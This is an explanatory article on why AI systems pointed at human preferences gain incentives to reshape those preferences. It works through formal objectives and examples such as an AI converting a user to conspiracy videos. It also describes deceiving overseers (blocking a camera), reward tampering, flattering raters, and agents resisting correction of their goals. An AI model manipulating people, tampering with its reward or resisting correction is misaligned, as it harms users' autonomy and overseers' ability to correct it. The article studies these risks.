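# An AI's incentive to reshape the humans whose preferences it is pointed at

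## What it means to point an AI at people who can change

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to what people intend or value. Many proposals give the system a goal that refers to people, such as "satisfy this user's preferences" or "do what humanity wants", and leave it to work out the details from evidence, so that its designers don't have to write out everything people value. But what people want changes over a lifetime, and an AI that advises, entertains or treats them can be one of the causes. Such a system can score well by changing the world to suit people's preferences, but also by changing those preferences to fit the world.

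### Why designers point instead of listing

Explicit goals tend to leave out something that matters. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines a very capable machine whose only goal is to cure cancer. Nothing in that goal rules out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on. A kinder-sounding goal has the same problem. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard once proposed training a simple system to recognize happy faces and voices, then building an intelligent one to maximize that happiness. Soares points out that the easiest way to do this is to manufacture enormous numbers of animatronic dolls that set off the recognizer. Hibbard later conceded the flaw.

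Soares concludes that patching a goal by adding clauses, though a natural response, is neither feasible nor safe. Each clause closes one route, and the machine keeps searching for the nearest one still open. If the designers require real humans, the machine could drug them. If they forbid drugs, it could act directly on the pleasure centers of the brain. Both routes involve altering the person's own body.

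Soares's alternative borrows from image recognition. Writing a formal test for whether a video contains a cat is hopelessly difficult, but engineers can train a program to recognize cats from labeled examples. Soares calls this "a level of indirection", and an AI might learn what people value in a similar way.

An *optimizer* is a system that searches for the actions that score highest by its goal. A *reward function* gives each outcome or action a numerical score, and here it stands for what a person wants at a given time. A *value pointer* is the part of an AI's goal that specifies whose values count by referring to certain people instead of listing their values. Abram Demski explains in *The Pointers Problem* that pointers are attractive because an AI can have the goal of cooperating with people while knowing very little about them, so the goal can be far simpler than the values it refers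 to.

Something like this already guides commercial AI systems. Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), a long document about how they should behave. It generally favors judgment over strict rules, because rules often fail to anticipate every situation. It asks Claude to attend to a person's immediate desires, final goals, autonomy and wellbeing, all of which Claude has to find out from the person. It also says the acceptable kinds of reliance on Claude are those a person "would endorse on reflection". Because none of this is a formula to maximize, the arguments about optimizers apply to Claude only so far as training has made it behave like one.

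### Which Alice?

Pointing an AI at a person's preferences works well as long as those preferences don't change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives an everyday example in which they do. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells the assistant to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food.

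"Do what Alice wants" can now mean following her earlier wishes or her later ones. The earlier Alice gave her instruction to cover moments like this one, which is a reason to refuse. But the later Alice is the one who is there, and an assistant that always held people to their old instructions would leave them no way to change their minds. Better information about Alice would not help, since the assistant may know both sets of wishes perfectly. Carroll and colleagues assume full knowledge of people's preferences throughout their analysis and still find no neat way to choose.

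In a further version of the story, the assistant does influence Alice. Its developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about her health raises her satisfaction more than constantly encouraging good habits. So it ignores her first request and supports her routine of unhealthy meals. Alice ends up truly satisfied and approves of how the assistant influenced her, though the earlier Alice might have found the outcome horrifying and called the influence manipulation.

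Carroll and colleagues represent the difference between the two Alices in a formal model of changing rewards. The reward function depends on the person's *cognitive state*, written θ, which is everything about them at a given time that affects how they judge outcomes. Alice gives the same burger a low reward in one state and a high reward in another. The phrase "Alice's preferences" doesn't specify which reward the assistant should use, so somebody has to decide.

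Psychological evidence collected by Kanwal and Tran (2026) in *Constructive Alignment* suggests that cases like Alice's are not rare. Hunger and arousal alter what people find desirable. After choosing between two options, people often come to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, especially if their initial preference was weak. People also favor a medical treatment more when a doctor describes its results as a survival rate than as a mortality rate, even though the odds are identical. This last finding is a problem for any value pointer, because it means that asking people what they want can affect the answer. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses the term *performative target shift* for the general effect, in which an AI's actions influence the preferences by which people will later judge it. Personal assistants are exposed to this effect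 because, according to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), they take the user's currently inferred preferences as their target and make no allowance for changes in the user.

Someone can influence a person's preferences without having an incentive to. A doctor who mentions survival rates may change which treatment a patient prefers but have no interest in which one the patient picks. The worry about optimizers is that when changing a person would raise the score, the search for high-scoring actions will tend to find actions that change them.

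### Deceiving, tampering and changing

An AI can also get a good score from people without either giving them what they want or changing what they want. These cases are easy to confuse with Alice's, but they need different remedies.

Deception gives a person false beliefs without changing their preferences. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) recounts a well-known example in which researchers used human feedback to train an AI to pick up a ball. The AI instead learned to block the camera's view of the ball with its hand, so that it seemed to have succeeded. The people watching still wanted the ball picked up, but they wrongly believed that it had been.

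Tampering changes the measurement, not the person. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines reward tampering as altering the reward function, the scoring method or the test environment, as opposed to exploiting flaws that are already there. An assistant would be tampering if it edited the file holding Alice's ratings, which would improve her recorded rating but leave her as dissatisfied as before.

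The remaining possibility, and the only one discussed here, is that the assistant changes the person. When the assistant has led Alice to prefer fast food, she knows what she is eating, the rating form works, and her high rating accurately reflects what she now wants. A rough way to distinguish the cases is to tell Alice everything the assistant did and ask her to rate again. If the assistant had deceived her, she would lower her rating. If it had altered the file, her new rating would not match the recorded one. If it had changed her preferences, she might well give the same rating again.

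Real cases can mix deception with preference change. If the assistant had soothed Alice by telling her that burgers are harmless, learning the truth might bring her old wishes back. But preferences can also change without a lie. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) treats deception as a special case of manipulation because someone can manipulate a person without planting a false belief. The paper also discusses *feedback tampering*, in which an AI manipulates the user into giving feedback that raises the AI's reward "but not user utility". That definition works while the user's preferences, by which utility is measured, stay the same. Once they have changed, utility has gone up by the new preferences and perhaps down by the old, and the definition can't be applied until someone chooses between them.

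Demski makes a related distinction between two kinds of *wireheading*, which means getting the reward signal directly instead of doing what the signal is supposed to reward. In what he calls the easy problem, the AI wireheads itself by seizing its own reward button. Designers can prevent this, in principle, by having the AI score each plan in advance by what the plan would achieve, instead of by the reward it expects to receive afterwards. A plan to seize the button then scores badly because it achieves nothing else. In the hard problem, the AI wireheads *us* by making our values easier to satisfy. Scoring plans in advance does not remove that incentive, since a plan that leaves people with easily satisfied values may achieve exactly what the AI's goal specifies.

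The available means differ greatly in how much of a person they can reach. From least to most:

- Persuasion changes what people want through words, images and the choice of what to show them.
- Drugs change the chemistry of the brain, and with it appetite, mood or drive, often only while the person keeps taking them.
- Gene editing rewrites a person's DNA, which could alter inborn dispositions and, if the edit is heritable, those of the person's descendants.
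- Brain implants are devices that record from or stimulate nerve cells directly, without going through the senses.
- Uploading would produce a working copy of a person's mind on a computer, where whoever controls the computer could edit it.

Of the five, persuasion is the one every chatbot already has. A designer could forbid the other four by name, though that risks repeating the patching Soares warns against. But a ban on all influence would leave an assistant unable to say anything. As Carroll, Chan and colleagues note, almost any AI system in contact with people will influence them.

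### Why an AI's loyalty to its goal does not help

A familiar argument in AI safety holds that a capable agent will protect its own goal. The entry *Preference stability* on the forum LessWrong illustrates this with Gandhi, who does not want anyone murdered. He would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he can foresee that he would then commit murders, and he judges that outcome by his current values. Likewise, a machine built to make as many paperclips as possible would refuse a modification that removed this goal, because fewer paperclips would result.

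An AI whose goal is to do what people want can protect that goal without protecting people's wishes, because the goal doesn't require those wishes to stay the same. When the assistant wins Alice over to fast food, its goal is still "do what Alice wants", word for word. Only her preferences have changed, so the AI has no more reason to object than it would have to any other plan that leaves her satisfied.

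A commenter on *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a LessWrong discussion of the goal-preservation argument, supplies notation that makes the gap easy to see. Write V for what the agent values and s_t for the state of the world at time t. An agent that maximizes the expected value of

Σ_t V_{t0}(s_t)

scores every future moment by the values it has at the starting time t0, as Gandhi does, and so it resists a change of values. An agent that maximizes the expected value of

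Σ_t V_t(s_t)

scores each moment by the values it has at that moment. The commenter observes that such an agent would want to modify itself at once so as to have goals that are very easy to achieve. Now let V stand for the values of the people an AI serves. The second formula becomes a pointer that follows people as they change, and the cheap way to a high score is to give *them* the easy goals. The first formula does protect the preferences people start with, although it does so by disregarding every later change of mind, including the good ones.

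The discussion concerns whether the Gandhi argument is sound. The paper under debate argues that an agent does nothing irrational by dropping a goal. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and will lose the wish overnight unless she presses a button. If she doesn't press it, she never fails at the goal while she still has it. A critic replies that her mistake comes earlier, when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall blue and keeping the goal is a necessary means to that. The reply seems right for any agent that cares on Monday about the state of the wall on Tuesday. But the answer matters little for an AI pointed at people whose preferences can change. An AI that dropped its goal would be unreliable for other reasons, and one that kept the goal "do what they want" could still change what they want. It might even resist designers who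 noticed the flaw and tried to rewrite the pointer.

A self-driving car with a weather vane on its hood, ordered to go wherever the vane points, would make its own wind as it moved, and that wind would turn the vane. The car would follow its orders exactly at every moment, but where it ended up would depend on how the car and vane affected each other, and no passenger would have chosen the destination. This can happen without any incentive. If the car were also an optimizer, scored on how closely its heading matched the vane, it could do well by finding a direction in which the vane stays put and continuing that way.

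### Four answers

A designer who wants to keep the pointer has to decide which changes in people it should follow. The AI could serve people as they are at each moment, whatever made them that way. The designer could instead fix the target at the start, either as what people want then or as an idealized version of it, such as AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would agree on if they knew more and thought better. A third option is to count only changes the AI did not cause, by estimating how people's preferences would have developed had it done nothing. The last is to count only changes that people endorse or reach through their own reflection, which requires a way to distinguish what *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) calls "legitimate" preference change from "illegitimate" change.

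## Serving people as they now are, and why it rewards changing them

Suppose a woman tells her AI assistant at twenty that she never wants children, but at thirty-five she wants them badly. Few people would approve of an assistant that kept steering her away from fertility clinics because of what she said fifteen years earlier. A value pointer that follows people as they are at each moment avoids this.

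### The case for obeying the living person

Carroll and colleagues criticize the rule of serving people as they now are, but they fairly state the intuition behind it, that the current self should judge each moment, "as they are the one experiencing that moment". Medicine already works roughly this way. If a competent adult refuses an operation today, the surgeon doesn't go ahead, even if the patient signed a consent form last month.

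Values also go out of date, because people form them around the situations they expect to meet, and situations change. Somebody who thought hard about privacy in 1985 had no reason to have a view on phones that record where their owners go. An AI tied to the preferences of people who had never encountered gene editing or mind uploading would have little guidance when those arrived. Few designers would knowingly align an AI with people's outdated values when they could ask those people what they value now.

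People's values can also change as they learn, so an AI with a fixed picture of those values can fall out of date. This is true of only some learning, because much of it is about facts. If Alice gives up a diet after finding out that it doesn't work, she still wants to be healthy, and the AI could keep up with her by keeping up with the facts. But someone who comes to love chamber music after years of hearing it has learned that something is worth wanting, not just corrected a false belief, and the AI would miss that change.

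An assistant that overrides a person's present wishes in favor of earlier ones also takes power over that person, as a guardian would, and the person can do less about it the more capable the assistant is. If such an AI served a whole society, it would hold later generations to the wishes of the generation that switched it on.

These arguments concern whose wishes an AI should respect. To turn them into a goal for an optimizer, someone has to specify a quantity for it to maximize, and the obvious way to do this creates an incentive that none of the arguments supports.

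### A model in which the person changes too

Researchers usually use a Markov decision process to model an AI that acts repeatedly. At each step t, the world is in some state s_t and the AI takes an action a_t. A transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state. A reward function R, which never changes, scores each step. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every situation. The AI looks for the policy with the highest expected total score over H steps, where H is its *horizon*.

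Carroll and colleagues let it change. Their model, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of states the world can be in, A is the set of actions open to the AI, and Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can reach. R_θ is a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state. The transition rule is

T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

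and it gives the probabilities of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state together. So an action can alter the world and also alter the person who will be judging it.

R_θ stands for what the best available method of learning preferences would produce for a person in state θ. It can reflect moods, mistaken beliefs and temptations as well as settled values, so a high score does not necessarily mean that the person's life is going well.

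In this notation, serving people as they now are becomes the *real-time objective*:

U_RT = Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

The person scores each step when it happens, as in the sum Σ_t V_t(s_t) from the debate about goal preservation.

Designers can adopt this objective without deciding to. A recommender system that learns to maximize clicks over weeks of use comes close to it, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. So would a chatbot that learned to maximize thumbs-up ratings over a long conversation. A programmer who notices that preferences change might add θ to the description of the world and keep a single reward function. The most natural version of that function scores each step by the θ at that step, which is the real-time objective again.

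### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Bob's AI system decides at each step whether to show him conspiracy videos. In his original cognitive state, he dislikes them and scores a step −100 with the videos and 10 without. Showing them turns him into a believer by the next step, and as a believer he scores a step 100 with the videos and −100 without. If the AI stops showing them, Bob goes back to his original state.

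Carroll and colleagues call a situation like this *normatively ambiguous*, meaning that no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. The original Bob wants the AI never to show him the videos, even if he becomes a believer, while Bob the believer wants it always to show them, even if he stops believing. The real-time objective ranks policies by their total reward, with each step scored by the reward function Bob has at that step.

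If the AI starts with the original Bob, doing nothing earns 10 per step, or 10H in total. Showing the videos at every step loses 100 at the first step, while Bob still objects, and earns 100 at each of the remaining H − 1 steps, for a total of 100H − 200.

| Horizon H | Do nothing | Show the videos at every step | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | Do nothing |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | Do nothing |
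| 3 | 30 | 100 | Show the videos |
| 4 | 40 | 200 | Show the videos |
| 5 | 50 | 300 | Show the videos |

When the horizon is three steps or longer, the best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted, and its advantage grows by 90 with each additional step.

A stronger objection from Bob would only delay this. If he gave the first video −1,000 instead of −100, the AI would need a horizon of 13 steps to come out ahead instead of three. His objection counts only once, but the believer he becomes gives the AI reward at every later step. Discounting later rewards helps only if the AI cares very little about the future. If each step counts for a fixed fraction γ of the step before and the AI looks ahead without limit, converting Bob at the original −100 still wins whenever γ is above 0.55, and engineers commonly set it above 0.9.

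None of this requires the AI to want to spread conspiracy theories. The paper defines an influence incentive as present when every optimal policy changes how the person's reward function develops, compared with the AI doing nothing. Whether the incentive exists therefore depends on the objective and the situation, and the definition includes influence that is a side effect.

### When influence must win

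Bob's numbers are invented, but Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result, Theorem 1, for a simple class of cases. These cases have finitely many states and actions, and each action has a definite result. The person has two possible cognitive states, the initial θ_N and the changed θ_C, each with its own reward function. They move to θ_C only if the AI takes a particular influencing action in a situation it can bring about, and they never go back.

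Write r̄(π, s, θ) for the average real-time reward per step that a policy π earns in the long run, starting from world state s and cognitive state θ:

r̄(π, s, θ) = lim_{h→∞} (1/h) × (U_RT over the first h steps)

Let s_0 be the starting state of the world and s′ its state just after the influencing action. The theorem applies if some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s′, θ_C) − max r̄(π_N, s_0, θ_N) > ε

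where ε is a positive number and the maximum is over all policies π_N that never change the person. In words, the AI can do better on average with the changed person than it ever could with the original one. If that is so, then at every sufficiently long horizon the real-time objective creates an influence incentive.

The proof generalizes the arithmetic for Bob. Changing the person takes a fixed number of steps, and the AI loses at most a fixed amount by doing it. After that, the AI gains more than ε per step on average, so over a long enough horizon its gains exceed the loss, however much the original person hates the process and however small the gain per step.

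Assuming that the person cannot change back simplifies the proof, but the incentive can arise without that assumption. For example, Bob would return to his old self if the AI stopped influencing him, so its best policy is to continue. The most important condition is that the changed person is easier to please. This requires comparing the scores of two different selves on one scale, and whether that is valid is disputed.

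Changing a few habits may be enough to make a person easier to satisfy. In one of the paper's examples, a person and a robot make soup together in a version of the cooking game Overcooked. Each soup takes three onions and one plate. The person cares about the score but also enjoys some jobs more than others. Their preference is a number θ between 0 and 1, and they get θ points of enjoyment for each onion they deliver and 1 − θ points for each plate. Doing a job makes them like it more, so each onion moves θ halfway to 1 and each plate moves it halfway to 0.

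Somebody who likes only plates gets one point of enjoyment per soup, while somebody who likes only onions gets three. If the person starts out liking only plates, the robot has an incentive to block the plates until they give up and start carrying onions. The habit of carrying onions then changes what they enjoy, without the robot having to persuade them.

The incentive can disappear when the change would make the person miserable. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but thinks he should drink two, and he scores this shortfall at −1. An AI could frighten him about dehydration until he aimed for three, and he would then drink two. But the anxious Charlie scores his situation at −5, so the AI does better by leaving him alone. The real-time objective therefore has the merit of discouraging changes that make people suffer, but it doesn't protect them from changes that leave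 them content.

### Letting the last self judge everything

A close relative of the real-time objective hands all the judging to the person at the end. Under the *final-reward objective*, the AI maximizes

U_FR = Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} R_{θ_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

where θ_H is the person's cognitive state once the last step is over. The attraction is hindsight. A patient may curse a physiotherapist for six weeks and then be grateful for thirty years, and the later verdict seems the better informed one. As Carroll and colleagues report, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein have defended a similar test for nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. On their view a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as they themselves judge afterwards.

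In Bob's case this objective is worse than the real-time one. If the AI does nothing, he ends in his original state and gives every step a score of 10. If it shows him the videos throughout, he ends as a believer and gives every step 100, including the first. The sum leaves out the −100 he gave the first video at the time, so converting him beats doing nothing by 100 to 10, even at a horizon of one step.

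Under the real-time objective, the AI at least has to make up for any distress it causes along the way. Under the final-reward objective, distress counts only if the last self still minds it, which gives the AI a reason to make sure that the last self doesn't. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has raised a related objection to Paul and Sunstein's test, which is that a person's approval after a nudge can mislead if the nudge manipulated them into having different preferences.

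Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots on people's judgments, can resemble this objective. Raters compare whole answers after reading them. If each word fragment counts as a step, the chatbot takes many steps that could influence raters before they rate the answer. Flattery, an authoritative tone or leaving out inconvenient information might each raise the rating.

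Carroll and colleagues admit that this stretches the idea of preference change, since the rater may change only their opinion of one answer. Also, the direct incentive is to influence the rater, who may never use the chatbot. Still, a style that wins over raters could easily work on users too.

### Shortening the horizon

In Bob's table, an AI that looked only one or two steps ahead would leave him alone, so one possible remedy is to shorten the AI's planning horizon. Some earlier researchers recommended this, while others found influence even at a horizon of one step, or thought that a longer horizon could remove some kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by showing that a longer horizon affects influence in several ways, some of which can increase it while others reduce it.

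A short-sighted AI cannot learn some kinds of influence. If changing a person takes N steps, an AI whose training covers fewer than N steps cannot complete the change, so it never learns that the change is rewarded. But this limit also applies to influence that people want. Teaching someone a difficult concept also takes many steps, so a tutor that plans only one remark at a time will teach it poorly.

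A short horizon can also keep an AI from benefiting from influence, even when it can influence people. For example, the AI can convert Bob in a single step but needs three steps to benefit from doing so.

Clickbait works the other way, because a misleading headline gets a click now but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers the reward at later steps. An AI that looks one step ahead will choose clickbait for any user who still trusts it. An AI with a longer horizon also counts the later losses, and generally does better with ordinary news. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason, and Carroll and colleagues describe the test as a success. They also point out that a longer horizon could lead the AI to other strategies, such as encouraging addiction, that a one-step system would not discover.

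A single kind of influence can even come and go as the horizon grows. In one worked example, doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influencing the person costs 10 at each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each time. What the AI should do depends on how far it looks:

- At a horizon of one step, it cannot change the person at all.
- From two to five steps, it can, but it would lose by doing so.
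- From six to fifteen steps, influence is the best policy.
- From sixteen steps on, doing nothing is best again.

Even a designer who knew all this might find no horizon that is safe for every kind of influence, because each kind has its own thresholds. In a more contrived example from the same paper, influence is the best strategy at every odd horizon but at no even one.

Designers may not even know how far ahead a system optimizes. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose each video by predicting how long the user would go on watching in that session. The prediction depended on what the user and the recommender would do afterwards, so the system took later effects into account even though it picked only one video at a time. Engineers who repeatedly deploy such a system and retrain it on the results are in effect following a standard procedure for finding the best long-run policy, because each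 retraining improves the estimate of long-run consequences and the next deployment acts on it.

Carroll and colleagues argue that, with accurate enough estimates, the process converges on what a fully long-sighted system would do. Real recommenders may fall well short of that because good estimates are hard to get, conditions change, and companies filter and reorder the results. Chatbot training is similarly ambiguous, since its horizon is many steps long if each word fragment counts as a step but only one step long if each reply does.

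Even making the AI look only one step ahead protects Bob only if he is not yet a believer. If something else had already made him one, the AI would keep showing him the videos, because he would now give them a score of 100.

### The reply that the changed person is satisfied

A defender of the real-time objective can accept every figure in Bob's table and still deny that it shows a problem. The believer really enjoys the videos and would hate to lose them. The Bob who objected no longer exists, and he was unhappy for only one of the five steps. The defender concludes that if the scores are right, converting Bob is the best thing to do, and onlookers who disagree are putting their own taste ahead of his.

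A more appealing case has the same scores as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which she doesn't want, or leave her alone. Once she is energized, she wants the nudges, even for times when she is tired. When tired, she scores being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. When energized, she scores being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100. Yet many people who recoil from what happens to Bob will think the trainer did Diana a favor. So it can't always be wrong for an AI to override someone's wishes and win their approval afterwards.

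Carroll and colleagues instead conclude that, because the two cases are mathematically identical, any rule that uses only the states, actions, transitions and scores in the model must treat both the same way. If nudging Diana is right and converting Bob is wrong, every such rule gets one of them wrong. They accept that a fuller description might distinguish the cases, but they doubt that designers could include everything relevant. An AI following the real-time objective would push Diana and Bob for the same reason, so a good result for Diana is no evidence that the AI should be trusted with Bob.

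The scores can be challenged. A Bob who truly dreaded becoming a believer might have scored the first video low enough to outweigh all the believer's later pleasure. The believer could then raise his own scores, and the original Bob could lower his again, with no natural place to stop. The paper compares this to strategic voting. The defender needs a reason to think −100 and 100 are the honest scores, and the real-time objective doesn't provide one.

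Another of the paper's examples is harder for the defender, because even the changed person doesn't approve of the influence. The original self rates inaction 5 and influence 0, while the changed self rates inaction 25 and influence 20. Both would rather the AI did nothing. But the changed self rates both options higher than the original self does, so the best policy is to influence the person at every step except the last. Over five steps this scores 0 + 20 + 20 + 20 + 25 = 85, against 25 for leaving them alone. The defender can no longer appeal to what the person wants, before or after the change, but only to the person being more satisfied.

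Someone who cares only about satisfaction may accept that result, but the case for serving people as they now are rested largely on their authority over their own lives. At the first step, the original Bob was the living person, and he gave the video −100. Over five steps, the real-time objective lets his reward be outweighed by those of four later Bobs, who exist only because the AI made them. An AI that respected his authority would not have shown him the video. It would also have considered what he wanted for his future, which was no videos even at the steps when he would be a believer. A designer could achieve this by having the AI judge its whole plan by Bob's initial reward function, although the preferences of later Bobs would then not count.

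## Fixing the target to people as they were at the start

If the AI judges every plan by what Bob wanted before the AI did anything, it gains nothing by turning him into a believer, because no later action can change what he wanted then.

Carroll and colleagues call this rule the *initial-reward objective*:

U_IR = Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} R_{θ_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

The only difference from the real-time objective is that θ_0, the person's cognitive state at the start, replaces θ_t. Over five steps, leaving Bob alone still earns 50, but showing him the videos throughout now earns −500, compared with 300 under the real-time objective. Each additional step widens the gap between leaving him alone and converting him by 110.

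This rule requires much less of a designer than the alternatives. The AI doesn't have to distinguish manipulation from education, or work out what people would have wanted without its influence, because changes in their preferences don't move the target. Advertisers and governments also can't redirect the AI by changing what people want, as they could if it followed people's current preferences.

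Some training may already work this way. Developers often build a model of what people want, then train a system to score well by that model, which stays fixed during training. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained this way for one user. If he approved of his unhealthy thought patterns when the developers built the model, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he was about to question them.

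### Agents that judge the future by their present goal

Researchers first worked out this remedy for a different problem, in which an AI can rewrite its own goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, imagine a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it replace its utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes, with one that always returns the maximum. Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates the future:

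- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. Installing the new function is an optimal policy for it.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its present function but predicts its own later actions as if the rewrite would not affect them. It is indifferent to the rewrite and might make it by accident.
- A *realistic* agent also scores the future by its present function, but it foresees that its altered self would stop trying to win at chess. It leaves the function alone.

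Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will modify itself only in ways that keep its actions optimal by its original utility function. When applied to a person's preferences, the hedonistic rule becomes the real-time objective, and the realistic rule becomes the initial-reward objective.

The realistic agent wants to keep its current utility function, so it will resist its designers' attempts to correct that function if they gave it the wrong one. If they meant the function to improve as the agent learned more, the agent will want to stop learning.

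*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to avoid some of this incentive. In its example, a small grid, an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. The agent's reward function is wrong at first and rewards rocks. Walking past the user corrects it, and the agent can also step on squares that flip its settings. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. An agent that judges the future by its current reward function, and foresees that a correction would change its later behavior, avoids the user and gathers rocks. But an agent that judges by its current function and plans as though it will keep pursuing that function whatever happens has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds.

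At each step k, an agent of this last kind chooses the action that looks best by

Σ_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; Θ_k)

where m is the final step and Θ_k is the reward function it has now. At the next step it may have a different function, and it plans by that one. A personal assistant designed along these lines would judge the whole future by what its user wants today and accept whatever the user wants tomorrow. It would not convert Bob, but if a friend converted him, it would start showing him the videos. It would also sometimes undo its own work, as the agent in the grid might push rocks into the goal area for a while and then clear them out to make room for diamonds.

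The guarantee depends on assumptions that software can meet more easily than people can. One is that the reward function is *private*, meaning that it doesn't itself affect the rest of the world. People's preferences do, because people act on them. Someone who loses interest in being fit, for example, stops going running. If an AI's fixed goal depends on what people do, the AI has a reason to change what they want, even though this cannot change its own goal. Everitt and colleagues also assume that a reward function is about the state of the world and not about which reward function comes later, whereas many people care a great deal about what they will come to want.

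### Derek, who would hate being a poet

Carroll and colleagues use an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show what can happen. In it, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life.

The best policy under the original Derek's preferences is to get him writing and keep him writing. Living as a poet then changes what he wants. From that point he scores every step at −10, so a hundred steps would total −1,000 under his new preferences. This doesn't affect the assistant's choices, because its goal includes only the preferences he had at the start. It therefore has an influence incentive, even though changing him doesn't change its target. Nothing in the objective limits the changed person's unhappiness, which Carroll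 and colleagues point out could be arbitrarily large.

Derek ends up unhappy and without the ambition that was supposed to justify the unhappiness. One could defend the assistant on the grounds that Derek said he wanted poetry more than happiness, and people often admire someone who accepts a hard life for their work, but those people usually still care about the work. An assistant that updated to his current preferences at each step would stop encouraging him once he came to hate the life, though it would start again if he regained the ambition.

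The problem may lie in using Derek's preferences as they were at the start. The original Derek may not have known that fulfilling his ambition would make him lose it, and if he had known, he might have wanted something else. This suggests fixing the target to an improved version of the person.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Carroll and colleagues call this the *privileged-reward objective*. It has the same form as the initial-reward objective but uses a cognitive state θ* that someone has judged to be the right one:

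U_PR = Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} R_{θ*}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

The paper's example of this approach is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Somebody has to choose θ*, and that is a moral decision that cannot be settled mathematically. Even a good choice would not remove every incentive to influence people. If an ideally informed Derek still wanted the poet's life, the assistant would still make the real Derek miserable.

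*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B would follow his *volition*, which is what he would have decided if he had known where the diamond was, rather than his actual decision. Yudkowsky extends this to shortcomings other than missing facts. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve and says it is to protect other people, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If he would be horrified by the plan once his hatred had faded, Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of his volition.

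CEV applies this to everyone. The AI models what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It acts where these extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky assesses an extrapolated wish by its *spread* (how unpredictable it is), *muddle* (how far it contradicts itself), and *distance* (how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now). The greater these are, the less the AI should rely on the wish as a reason to act, although even a distant wish can be a reason not to act. If the whole result is too chaotic, the AI should stop and call a programmer or shut down safely.

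Yudkowsky bases the extrapolation on the billions of people "as they exist today", which in practice would mean the people alive at launch. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later wiki page on the proposal, likewise uses "currently existing humans". That group includes young children, tribes that have never heard of AI, and any frozen patients doctors could revive. The page leaves out the dead, mainly because the living are a simple group to agree on and the extrapolation can reveal whether they would want the wishes of the dead to count. A commenter on the page doubts that the choice is obvious, since others could argue for including everyone who has ever lived, or future generations.

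Neither Yudkowsky nor Arbital gives a rule for people altered after launch, but parts of both works imply that altering them would make no difference. In Arbital's account, what a given person means by "right" at a given time is a constant defined by extrapolating from that person's brain. Editing the brain next year would not change what the person meant this year. Arbital also rejects simply predicting what civilization will think in a thousand years, partly because the AI would influence the answer.

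But Yudkowsky did not intend the first extrapolation to be permanent. He calls CEV an *initial dynamic*, a process for finding out what people would want to replace it with. He expects humanity's volition to change as people make decisions they have not yet made, and he wants the AI to leave those options open. Eventually, he thinks, people would be wise enough to decide by direct vote. If the AI extrapolated again from the people alive at that later time, or counted their votes, the new base would include anyone it had altered. Yudkowsky also saw that CEV depends on what people will come to value, which its own output helps to determine. He was still working out how to order the calculation so that it would not be circular.

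CEV protects against this kind of alteration only while its base stays fixed. Each later consultation that lets living people correct the system also gives the AI a chance to influence them beforehand.

### Defining the target by events before launch

Two more technical proposals specify the target through facts about the past. Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA (short for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance) uses a mathematical theory of how an agent can reason about the physical world it belongs to. The AI would:

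1. work out which programs the universe is running, where a human mind counts as a program;
2. pick out the programs that behave like agents;
3. keep only its own *precursors*, the agents whose behavior affected whether the AI would come to exist;
4. narrow these down to the likely user; and
5. infer the user's utility function and act to maximize it.

The second and fifth steps both use a measure of how well a program G serves a candidate utility function U:

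Pr_{π∼ξ}[U(⌈G⌉, π) ≥ U(⌈G⌉, G*)]

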